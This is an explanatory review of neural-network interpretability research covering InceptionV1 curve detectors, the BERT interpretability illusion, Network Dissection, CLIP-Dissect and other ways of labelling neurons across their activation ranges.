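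### Drawn curves and angles

Clear curves are rare in photographs and aren't labelled with their orientation or radius, so the dataset was a poor test of whether curves reliably make the neurons fire.

When the researchers rotated photographs, each neuron's response followed a bell shape centred on its preferred orientation. They then drew curves with different orientations and amounts of bend, and plotted the activation for each combination. Neuroscientists who study vision often run this kind of experiment, and have tested biological neurons with drawn curves.

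Some simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on the dataset. The most effective drawings had about the same orientation and bend as the curve in the feature visualization. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, as with the photographs. These results are strong evidence against the clock explanation, because a plain drawn arc has no hands, numerals or spokes.

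The drawings also help explain the weak activations. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii. A straight edge, the limiting case of a curve with infinite radius, partially activated them in a narrow band of orientations. Tighter curves activated them over a wider band because they contain more orientations.

The researchers then tested angles, since a neuron that fires for edges might respond to many shapes with a suitably oriented side. The neuron fired when one side of an angle lined up with its preferred curve, and fired most strongly when both sides did, which is when an angle looks most like that curve. When the researchers gradually rounded the corner, the strongest response rose at every step. They concluded that the neuron fires weakly for edges and angles as a result of the way the network detects curves.

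The plots also showed that tiny changes in orientation or bend, barely visible to a person, could move the activation by several standard deviations. A photograph with a weak activation may therefore still contain a good curve, only slightly different from one that would activate the neuron strongly. This might explain some of the curves that Cammarata found among weak activations, in which case they wouldn't be labelling errors or signs of a second function.

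Using the same drawings, the researchers found that curve detectors in two earlier layers, conv2d2 and mixed3a, fire strongly for curves at one orientation and weakly for curves at the opposite one, 180 degrees away. They called these weaker responses echoes and found none in mixed3b. The drawings can therefore reveal a weak second response, at least when it is to other curves.

### Does 3b:379 have a second function?

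The study concluded that any second function would have to be rare, which is a more cautious claim than the word "purity" suggests. The evidence supports this for second functions that produce strong firing. The optimised images, the top of the quilt and the blind sorting all point to curves, and a second strong response would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

The evidence is less conclusive for weak firing, mainly because of the other 45% of the neuron's output. Given the afterimages, labelling errors probably account for some of it, and noise may too. The researchers' experiments with edges and angles suggest a third explanation. Neither contains a curve, so a photograph of a straight edge belongs in the "unrelated" class even if the neuron is responding to it as expected. The 45% supports the study's account of the neuron if it is mostly edges and angles, and counts against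 it if it is mostly unrelated textures or objects, but the four classes can't separate these cases. Splitting "unrelated" into edges, angles, textures and everything else would have helped, especially with a second labeller.

In the invented neuron, a second function could contribute as much total activation as all the patches above 500 and still go unnoticed. Suppose that 5,000 patches contain some particular texture and produce activations between 0 and 200, averaging 100. They would provide 4.5% of the total activation, slightly more than the 741 patches above 500. But about 95,000 patches have activations between 0 and 200, so a labeller who looked at 50 of them would expect to see the texture only two or three times, and would put it under "unrelated".

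The feature visualizations of curve detectors contain small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and the neurons seem to respond to them. The researchers called this combing. They couldn't explain it, but considered three possibilities without favouring any of them. One was that curves in the modern world often come with such lines, as on wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim. Another was that the network might sometimes use curve detectors to help detect fur, which would be a second, though closely related, use. The third was that combing might just be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

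The weights provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of images, though the researchers did not understand many of the smaller weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights by hand and compared its curve neurons with those in InceptionV1. The two sets of neurons responded similarly to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the researchers understood how InceptionV1 detects curves. The comparison can't rule out a weak response to something else, because it used only curves.

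### An unusually clear family

The researchers chose these neurons as a case that might persuade sceptics, rather than at random. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes curve detectors as probably the best-characterised neurons in the network. A good result for 3b:379 shows that a neuron can keep roughly the same meaning over most of its range, but gives little idea of how many do. The hand-sorting covered only one of the ten neurons in the family, although the researchers expected its main lessons to apply to the other nine.

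The ten neurons in the curve-detector family also cover orientations less evenly than the label implies. When the researchers plotted the neurons' preferred orientations around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They attributed these gaps partly to other neurons in the network, called double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two different orientations.

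Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the layer and found features for several of the missing orientations. One double-curve detector split mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. A stronger penalty on the number of active features weakened the double-curve feature and strengthened the single-curve ones. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and that the original neuron was combining two separate features. If so, a label like "curve detector" would be true of the neuron at every strong activation but would not show that it combines two features.

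Curve detection doesn't depend on InceptionV1's design. The Circuits researchers found curve neurons in every vision model they explored in detail, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports similar features in the second layer of a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. Each responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover every angle. Curve neurons are therefore a sound choice for a detailed study, though not necessarily typical of other neurons. When Goh and colleagues repeated the blind sorting on more abstract neurons in CLIP, they found one whose medium and strong activations had clearly different meanings.

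## Why can top examples suggest a concept the neuron does not track?

The label for 3b:379 is supported by evidence from drawn curves, weights and blind sorting, as well as by its top-activating images. Most neurons are studied far less, and a labeller has little to go on except the resemblance among their top examples. A 2013 experiment suggested that this resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks.

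### Random directions have coherent top images too

A layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, one per unit, which together form a vector φ(x). Reading a single unit means picking out one number from the list. A researcher can instead choose a random direction, which is a vector v with random entries, and compute the dot product

v·φ(x) = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x).

This mixes all the units in arbitrary proportions. Training gave the network no reason to make that particular mixture mean anything.

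In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ranked images by the activation of single units and by the projection of a layer's activations onto random directions, using images the networks had not trained on. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s with a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction were nearly all 5s. They repeated the comparison on AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, and the top images for each unit and each random direction again seemed to share a theme. They concluded that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

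If the top examples for almost any direction look alike, we should expect a neuron's top examples to look alike whether its label is good or bad. Their resemblance is then weak evidence that the network uses the neuron to detect what they share. Labellers usually infer that the neuron detects the shared property because ten images would hardly look alike by accident. The resemblance may well be no accident, but the inference fails if almost any other direction would produce one too.

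In this informal experiment, the researchers judged a few rows of images by eye. They did not count how many directions looked coherent or compare the rows with images chosen at random. They also noted that a unit's top-activating images don't explain its behaviour on other inputs.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion about units by using a stricter test. They had a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, such as windows, wood and the colour red. Most of the labels applied to particular pixels, though those for textures and scenes covered whole images. For each unit, they marked the regions with the highest 0.5% of activations and measured the overlap with each concept:

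overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region).

A unit counted as a detector if its best overlap exceeded 0.04. The researchers then rotated the layer's vectors at random, which made each new unit a mixture of the old ones but kept the layer's information the same. The new units matched fewer concepts, which means that the matches depended on the original units and not just on the information in the layer.

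The two results are compatible because finding something that ten images have in common is easier than finding a unit that matches one fixed concept across a whole dataset. Even the stricter test requires little overlap. If the two regions are the same size, an overlap of 0.04 means that each covers less than 8% of the other. The test also uses only the top of the activation range.

### Neuron 221 in BERT

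Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran a better-controlled version of the comparison on text. BERT is a Google language model that researchers often use to turn a sentence into a vector, called an embedding. The team took the final-layer vector for the special marker at the start of each sentence and treated each of its 768 numbers as a neuron.

They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora.

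| Corpus | Content | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia | A random subset of the English edition | 203,736 |
| Toronto BookCorpus | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

On Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of particular songs. A researcher who saw only these might have labelled it a neuron for song titles, or for that way of phrasing a question. On QNLI, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as the announcement of talks about a new football stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. The model was the same each time, so at most one of these descriptions could fully describe what the neuron tracks, and probably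 none did.

### What blind annotators found

To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators examined each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not which of the three kinds it was. A pattern had to cover at least three sentences, and could be a topic, a repeated phrase or something structural like sentence length.

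| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

This strengthens the evidence for the earlier observation about random directions, at least for BERT. The patterns were also about equally strong. When annotators found one, it covered 6.8 of the ten sentences on average for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences. So the top examples contain real regularities, but they don't distinguish a neuron from an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

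Across the four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after grouping annotations that meant the same thing. The study was small, with five to eight neuron sets from each corpus, and results varied between corpora. In the novels, both annotators found a pattern in three of the six neuron sets and in two of the six sets from random directions.

### Three causes of the illusion

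Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the corpora. Each corpus covers a narrow part of the range of possible English sentences, and different corpora occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space. Sentences clustered by corpus on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a given direction in one corpus may therefore lie far from those farthest along it in another.

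The researchers explained why patterns appear at all by pointing out that neighbouring sentences in the space resemble each other. The ten sentences that lie farthest in any direction, even a random one, often come from the same region, so they tend to be about similar things.

They tested this idea by comparing how close the top ten sentences were to one another in the full 768-dimensional space with how close each was to its ten nearest neighbours. They scored how much the two distributions overlapped. The average score was 0.026 for sets in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others, a difference very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004). The evidence was weaker within QNLI (p = 0.09) and Wikipedia (p = 0.064) taken separately. The paper concludes that the patterns arise primarily from this local resemblance. The scores show that patterns and local resemblance tend to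 occur together, but they can't establish how much of the pattern local resemblance accounts for.

The remaining cause was the annotators. One person found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets, sometimes several in one set. A person working alone would have reported a pattern in about a third of the sets of random sentences, which gives an idea of how often people see a pattern that means nothing. Requiring two people to agree reduced the share to 14%.

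### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The paper separates three ways in which the model might represent a concept, using mathematics as an example:

- **Global concept:** there is a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more and more common, wherever in the space one starts.
- **Dataset-level concept:** there is such a direction, but it only works within the region that one corpus occupies.
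- **Local concept:** sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

A label like "this neuron detects mathematics" implies a global concept, but a list of ten top sentences can look the same if the concept is dataset-level or local. Lower activations could help distinguish a dataset-level concept from a local one. As activation falls, mathematical sentences should thin out gradually if mathematics is a dataset-level concept along the neuron's direction, but may disappear abruptly if they are a local cluster that happens to lie at the far end.

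Top examples can also hide a global concept that the neuron does track. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top ten may share a more noticeable concept than the one the neuron tracks. Bolukbasi and colleagues also imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a dataset where each sentence expresses exactly one. Its top ten sentences might each express a different concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

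### Counting words across the whole range

To look for global concepts without relying on top examples, the researchers sorted the sentences in a corpus by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given token appeared in each. They called the pair of neuron and token monotonic if the count rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step. For example, "quick" became steadily less common on Quora as the activation of neuron 275 increased.

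This test uses the neuron's whole activation range. On Quora, each quintile contains nearly 33,000 sentences, so the top ten hardly affect the result.

Five numbers in random order have a 2/5! (about 1.7%) chance of being monotonic. The researchers tested 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus. Within a single corpus, between 22.7% and 29.6% of pairs were monotonic, far more than expected by chance. Only 1.9% were monotonic in all four corpora, so most of the relationships found in one corpus did not hold in all the others.

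However, about 1.6% of pairs rose in all four corpora or fell in all four. If the corpora were unrelated, the expected figure, based on the single-corpus rates, would be about 0.06%, some 25 times lower. This is the paper's evidence that BERT has some global directions, despite the illusion.

Those directions may not match anything a labeller would call a concept. The tokens that most often changed monotonically were the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are", although "god" and "she" were also in the top twenty. Sentence length might explain some of the changes, since longer sentences contain more of most common words.

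### Were a few odd sentences responsible?

Top-ten lists contain only extreme cases, so the researchers also checked whether a few unusual sentences were producing the illusion. On Quora, one question about the meaning of a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and a question about songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher was in the top ten for 40. The 1% of sentences with the greatest average distance from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists.

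This makes the song questions among neuron 221's top examples look less informative. Such questions may be unusual sentences on Quora that produce extreme activations in many neurons.

But outliers explained only part of the illusion. The 7,680 top-ten places contained 4,551 different sentences, most of which appeared only once or twice. The researchers report that the illusion persisted when they removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and also when they removed the most distant 10%. They don't give new pattern counts for these reduced sets, so it is hard to tell whether the illusion weakened.

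### What the BERT result covers

The illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated is a disagreement between the top-activating examples in different datasets. They didn't check whether the pattern in neuron 221's top Quora examples continued among Quora questions that activated it moderately. The word counts cover the full activation range, but they concern individual tokens, not the patterns that annotators found.

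The result also concerns an unusual kind of neuron, the 768 coordinates of BERT's final embedding. The language-model neurons described earlier sit inside MLP layers, where an activation function acts on each one separately. This makes an MLP neuron more likely to have a role of its own, so it would be less surprising for a coordinate of the final embedding to behave like a random direction. The 80% and 82% figures therefore can't be assumed to apply to MLP neurons. The researchers looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and thought the illusion occurred there too.

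Later papers interpret the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues differently. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) says it shows that top examples can give conflicting results across datasets because of subtle polysemanticity. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) take it to mean that none of the concepts found in a dataset reflects what a neuron encodes. That is stronger than the original claim, given the evidence for some global directions. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) discuss the illusion in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* and add that behaviour outside the strongest activations deserves study. That is a reasonable concern, but Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't test it.

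The two problems partly overlap. The researchers compared the ranges of each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of corpora and found that only 38% of these ranges overlapped. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. If those two corpora were merged, the new top ten would show only one of the patterns, and the other would appear lower in the range.

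### Four ways a label can fail

A label drawn from top examples can be wrong because of the dataset, the part of the activation range they cover, a correlated cue or the reader's interpretation, and each cause needs its own test.

| Failure | What has happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dataset | The label fits strong examples in one dataset but not in others | Collect top examples separately from several different datasets |
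| Wrong part of the range | The label fits strong examples but not weaker ones in the same dataset | Sample examples at lower activations and check them against the label |
| Correlated cue | The neuron responds to something that usually accompanies the labelled concept | Find or make inputs that contain one without the other |
| Pattern supplied by the reader | The examples have no meaningful theme, but someone found one | Hide the source of the examples and mix in randomly chosen sets |

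Passing one of these tests is little evidence of passing the others. A researcher could sample every level of neuron 221's activation on Quora, find that questions about songs gradually become less common as activation falls, and still be wrong about what the neuron responds to on Wikipedia. Another could find the same theme in the top examples from ten different corpora without learning anything about the middle of the activation range.

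Some neurons respond to different content at different activation strengths, which is the clearest reason to look at weaker activations too. An optimised input can be similarly misleading. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) repeats Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise resembling television static. A program that searches for the input that most activates this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that activate it most in practice.

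Correlated cues are common in photographs. When Zhou and colleagues compared their automatic labels with ones people had written, the algorithm had labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people wrote "windows". Both labels can fit the same top images, because crosswalks have stripes and rows of windows form a grid. Testing the second unit on a chessboard might settle which label is right, as drawn arcs did for the clocks that activated 3b:379, but more pictures of office blocks wouldn't.

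The middle of the activation range can sometimes reveal a correlated cue. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model that had learned a known bias, which appeared in its moderately activating examples but not in its maximal ones. The paper then tests the approach on two standard datasets with misleading correlations, including Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. The researchers used moderately activating images to find exceptions to the correlation, then fine-tuned the model on them to improve its performance on those less common groups.

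Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a waterbird plus 2 for a watery background. The images with the highest activation, 5, have both, so a labeller would probably write "waterbird". A few images of land birds on lakes, each with an activation of 2, would show that the background matters too.

If the neuron responded only to water, the lower range would help less, because a land bird on a lake would activate it as strongly as a duck. Land birds on water would be among the top examples, but they would be rare. If 5% of the watery images show land birds, there is about a 60% chance that none of the top ten does. The most reliable test is to paste the same bird onto a water background and a land background.

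Testing whether the reader supplied the pattern requires comparing the neuron's top examples with random sets of examples. Comparing them with the top examples of random directions tests whether the neuron stands out from arbitrary mixtures of neurons. In the BERT study, the neurons passed the first test but failed the second, because their top sentences did have something in common, but so did those of almost any direction.

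### More varied text and more stable neurons

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended that researchers test their interpretations on several datasets. A single varied dataset can provide part of the same check. Neo and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing, and examined the 20 that most strongly activated each neuron. Of 50 such sets of 20, all drew on at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and 46 drew on three or more. A pattern that holds across several sources is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

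This only reduces the problem. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron might reach its maximum in only one kind of text, which would then supply all its top prompts. The BERT figures suggest that this could happen often, since most pairs of corpora had separate top-ten ranges. Keeping a top-ten list for each component of a mixed dataset would avoid the problem with little extra work.

Neo and colleagues had another reason to expect fewer illusions. They chose what they call next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match the embedding of one token. When such a neuron fires strongly, the model usually predicts that token. The weights determine this role, so it doesn't change with the corpus.

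A neuron can play the same role in response to different inputs. In GPT-2 Large, a neuron that promotes the word "number" received input from one part of the model in phrases like "peaked at number one", and from another in phrases like "passport number". A labeller who looked only at the inputs might see two unrelated patterns, music charts and official documents, although the neuron promotes "number" in both. The study selected the 40 best matches in each of the last five layers, so it shows that neurons with stable roles exist, but not that they are typical. It also examined only their strongest activations.

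Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the BERT finding, that explanations change with the dataset, among the reasons researchers moved away from studying neurons. They respond by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is good evidence that some disagreements between input-based labels are harmless. But a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so the choice of dataset may still matter.

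### The November 2026 dispute over datasets

The argument resumed in November 2026 after researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied MLP neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and reported that most had a single role or one dominant role. They had evidence beyond coherent top examples. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. AI agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if a description captured only an accidental theme.

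Four days later, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but argued that everything depends on the prompts and documents behind it. The post's reasoning is that people want interpretability partly in order to anticipate surprising behaviour in new situations. A description that works on familiar text may not help with that. It proposes testing neurons on several kinds of unusual input:

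- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself;
- nonsense made from random words;
- odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour;
- system prompts and other documents that receive special emphasis in training;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The post contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on any of these. The BERT study makes the concern plausible, because even a dataset as large as 164,246 Quora questions gave a misleading picture of neuron 221. A large corpus may still lack the kind of text on which a label would fail.

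Some inputs are too unusual to count against a label. Baeumel and colleagues optimised artificial inputs to activate 924 BERT neurons. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the single vocabulary word that activated each neuron most. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt explanations of neurons in terms of words. But the artificial inputs were unlike any word in the vocabulary, and BERT never receives anything like them in normal use, so a label could ignore them and still describe everything the neuron does on real text. Jailbreaks and system prompts should still count, because people do give them to language models.

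## Does a neuron respond to different things at different strengths?

Network Dissection and several later methods run a neuron on every image in a dataset but describe only its strongest activations. Between 2022 and 2025, other researchers examined weaker activations too and found that many neurons respond to different things at different strengths. In late 2026, researchers studying language models replied that the weaker responses are mostly related to the stronger ones, or contribute the same thing to the model's output.

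### Matching concepts to the top 0.5%

Network Dissection enlarges a unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and selects the pixels with the highest 0.5% of activations. It compares the selected region with the region labelled as each concept, dividing the number of pixels in both by the number in either to get the intersection over union (IoU). The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label if its IoU exceeds 0.04. An activation just below the activation cut-off counts the same as zero, and one just above it counts the same as the maximum.

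The cut-off also affects which concepts can become the label. The selected pixels make up 0.5% of the total, so if a concept covers 5% of all pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.5/5, or 0.1. If sky covers 20%, its IoU can't exceed 0.025, so "sky" fails the test even if every strong activation falls on sky. A lower cut-off selects more pixels, which makes it easier for a large concept to become the label. The label may then change even if the unit responds to the same thing at every strength. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) found that moving the cut-off favoured some kinds of label over others.

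### A formula for each part of the range

Mu and Andreas had extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas such as "cat OR dog", but kept the 0.5% cut-off. La Rosa and colleagues applied the formulas to all of a unit's non-zero activations. They divided the activations into five groups with K-means, an algorithm that places each number with the nearest of five averages. Because each activation is a single number, the groups are neighbouring ranges that don't overlap. For each range, they searched for the three-concept formula with the highest IoU, joining the concepts with OR, AND or AND NOT.

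The older search took more than an hour per unit for the top range alone. La Rosa and colleagues cut this to under two minutes. They used the sizes and outlines of the marked regions to estimate the best score each formula could reach, then skipped formulas that couldn't score highest. This made it practical to repeat the search for five ranges.

Their main results come from the last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, tested on photographs of scenes with human-drawn outlines around the objects. The default labels in the last column combine very common concepts, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey".

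| Range | Average IoU of the best formula | Activations in the range that fall on the formula's pixels | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

When the researchers ran the same search on untrained networks, every range received labels of this kind. They concluded that the search returns these default labels for random activations, and called the ranges that received them unspecialized. In DenseNet-161, where they read a layer without a ReLU, the unspecialized ranges were around zero. The middle range had a default label in 95% of units, compared with 5% for the most negative range and 5% for the most positive.

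The untrained networks were a useful control, but IoU favours large labels when a range covers many pixels. Suppose a unit's weakest range covers a third of all pixels. An unrelated label that covers half the pixels would score 0.25 by chance. A concept that covers 5% of the pixels would score only 0.15, even if all its pixels fell within the range. The search would choose the unrelated label, although the unit fires weakly on every example of the smaller concept. An unspecialized range may therefore still contain a real response that IoU misses.

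La Rosa and colleagues often saw what they called progressive specialization above the weakest ranges. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rose. Lower activations also tended to fall on the surroundings of the object that produced the highest ones. Part of this pattern may come from how the method enlarges the activations. Interpolating a coarse grid puts intermediate values between a strong value and a zero, so the middle ranges will include a border around each strongly activating object. The best label for that border will often be whatever surrounds the object, such as sky or buildings.

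### From 31% of units to 85%

Unit 368 is harder to explain as a blurred response to one object. Its labels included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park, each at a different activation level. To find out how common such mixtures are, La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels were related across all five activation ranges, and found that about 85% were polysemantic. Mu and Andreas had found that 31% were polysemantic when they looked only at the highest activations.

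Checking five ranges gives a unit five chances to count as polysemantic, so the share of polysemantic units can rise even if the lower ranges are no more mixed than the top one. If each range had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, independently of the others, the chance that none of the five would contain them is 0.69⁵, or about 16%. The other 84% of units would count as polysemantic, close to the 85% that La Rosa and colleagues found. The real ranges aren't independent, and the researchers also compared labels between ranges, so this calculation doesn't explain their result. It does show that the rise from 31% to 85% is weak evidence that lower activations are less coherent.

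The total also depends on how strictly the inspectors judged default labels. About 93% of units had a default label in their weakest range, so if the inspectors had always treated "Black OR Blue OR Grey" as unrelated to a unit's other labels, at most about 7% could have passed. They apparently excused some default labels. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledged that the judgement was subjective and that the numbers were only an indication.

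The list of available concepts also limits what anyone can conclude about unit 368. A windmill, a closet and an amusement park could share a visual pattern, such as slats or thin repeated bars. If the dataset has no label for that pattern, the search can only match it to objects that contain it, and may return different objects in each range. The unit would then look polysemantic even if it responded to a single pattern.

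### How far down a one-word label fits

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) introduced a method that doesn't need marked pixels. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image. They then averaged the neuron's activations over all positions in each image and chose the word whose scores across the images best matched those averages. But their preferred rule for measuring the match used only the 100 images that activated the neuron most.

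An experiment in the paper's appendix used the neurons that seemed easiest to interpret in ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, and drew images at random from the 0.1%, 1% and 5% that activated each neuron most. The labels usually fitted images from the top 0.1%. In the top 1% and 5%, many images showed quite different things that were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours continued to fit better than labels for more complex concepts. Because these neurons had the clearest labels, the mismatch is unlikely to be limited to badly labelled neurons.

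Oikarinen and Weng pointed out that the dataset contains few images of any one complex concept, so some drift was to be expected. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50,000 photographs, 50 in each of 1,000 categories, so one category is enough to fill the top 0.1% of images. A perfect sea lion detector's top 0.1% would contain every sea lion photograph. The other 450 images in its top 1% would have to show something else, perhaps seals or wet rocks, even if the neuron barely responded to them. A red detector wouldn't have this problem, because red objects appear in thousands of photographs. Percentiles alone can't show whether a neuron responds to something else or the dataset has run out of examples. The activations would help, because in the second case they should drop sharply after the last sea lion.

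An overly specific label can also make a neuron seem to respond to different things at different strengths. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152 "zebra", although Oikarinen and Weng thought it was probably just detecting stripes. Someone who checked weaker activations against "zebra" might find striped shirts and awnings and conclude that the neuron had several functions, even though the label "stripes" would fit all of these images.

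### A neuron as a weighted sum of concepts

In 2024 the same two researchers proposed a label that covers the whole range without dividing it. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron's activation on an image x as

activation(x) ≈ w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …,

where P(c | x) is the probability that the image contains concept c and w is the weight of that concept. They turned to this approach after ablation experiments in which the highest activations accounted for only a small part of a neuron's effect.

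They fitted the sum to a neuron's average activation on 70% of the validation photographs to find the weights. They added concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stopped when another concept no longer improved the predictions enough. They tested the result on held-out photographs. The concepts and probabilities came either from the dataset's own categories or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

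They argued that a weighted sum is simpler than the clustered method, which gives each neuron up to 15 concepts joined by logical operators. A single sum can also explain why a neuron responds to different things at different strengths, without a separate mechanism for each part of the range. If skis have a large weight and dogs a smaller one, ski photographs will dominate the highest activations and dog photographs the weaker ones.

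Two neurons from the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 show different kinds of change across their activation ranges. The researchers divided each neuron's range, from zero to its maximum, into eight equal intervals and plotted which ImageNet categories appeared in each.

- **Neuron 140** responded mostly to birds at every level, but different types of bird appeared at different strengths.
- **Neuron 136** responded to snow and skiing when it fired strongly, and to dog-like animals when it fired more weakly. Its formula begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

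For neuron 140, "bird" is a reasonable label for the whole activation range, but a labeller who looked only at the top examples might have named a particular kind of bird. For neuron 136, a label based on the top examples would miss the dogs, as the older labelling methods did.

Two features of the experiment make the weaker dog response harder to interpret. ImageNet has more than a hundred categories of dog, so dogs make up over a tenth of the photographs, and some will appear at weak activations of almost any neuron. They are evidence of a response to dogs only if their share at those activations is larger than their share of the whole dataset. The researchers also averaged the activation over the whole image. Snow often fills a photograph, so a neuron that responded equally strongly to snow and to dog fur at each position could still have a higher average on the snow scene.

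The two responses might be connected. Huskies pull sleds, and ImageNet has categories for dog sleds and for several breeds of sled dog. If neuron 136 fires more for huskies than for poodles when neither is near snow, its dog response could be part of a winter-travel theme. If it responds equally to all dogs, "snow and dogs" is a better description. The breed categories would make this easy to check.

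Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums of a few concepts describe a neuron's full activation range much better than one concept does, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. On average across ResNet-50's last stage, predictions from the better version of their method had a correlation of about 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's single words. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation.

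### Hand-labelled neurons in CLIP

The charts for neurons 136 and 140 imitate ones that Cammarata made for *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Those charts covered the Donald Trump neuron, a mental health neuron, and regional neurons, which respond to particular parts of the world. ImageNet has no category for mental health, so its labels would have been little use. Cammarata instead sorted the images by hand, as in the curve-detector study.

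This lets the labeller choose categories that suit the neuron, which neither ImageNet nor a list of marked objects allows, but it also makes the result depend on how finely the labeller divides the images. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to photographs of a politician and moderately to those of the politician's colleagues. The chart will show a change of meaning as activation falls if the politician and the colleagues have separate categories, but not if they share one. The study's categories were fine enough to show a clear difference between medium and strong activations in one CLIP neuron, but broader categories might have hidden it.

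### Do concepts occupy separate bands?

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) proposed that each concept a language model neuron responds to has a characteristic band of activation strengths. If these bands did not overlap, a researcher could tell from the activation alone which concept was present.

Researchers recorded how strongly each neuron responded to texts that people had already sorted into classes, such as world news, sport, business, and science and technology. The activations for each class usually formed a bell curve. In the neurons most important for a class, the curves for different classes had different centres and limited overlap. The less important the neuron, the more the curves overlapped.

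A "neuron" in this study is one coordinate of a layer's output vector, like those Bolukbasi and colleagues examined in BERT, rather than an MLP neuron with its own activation function. Each coordinate is positive or negative on nearly every input, so its distribution lacks the familiar spike at zero and long tail. The results therefore don't show that MLP neurons have separate bands.

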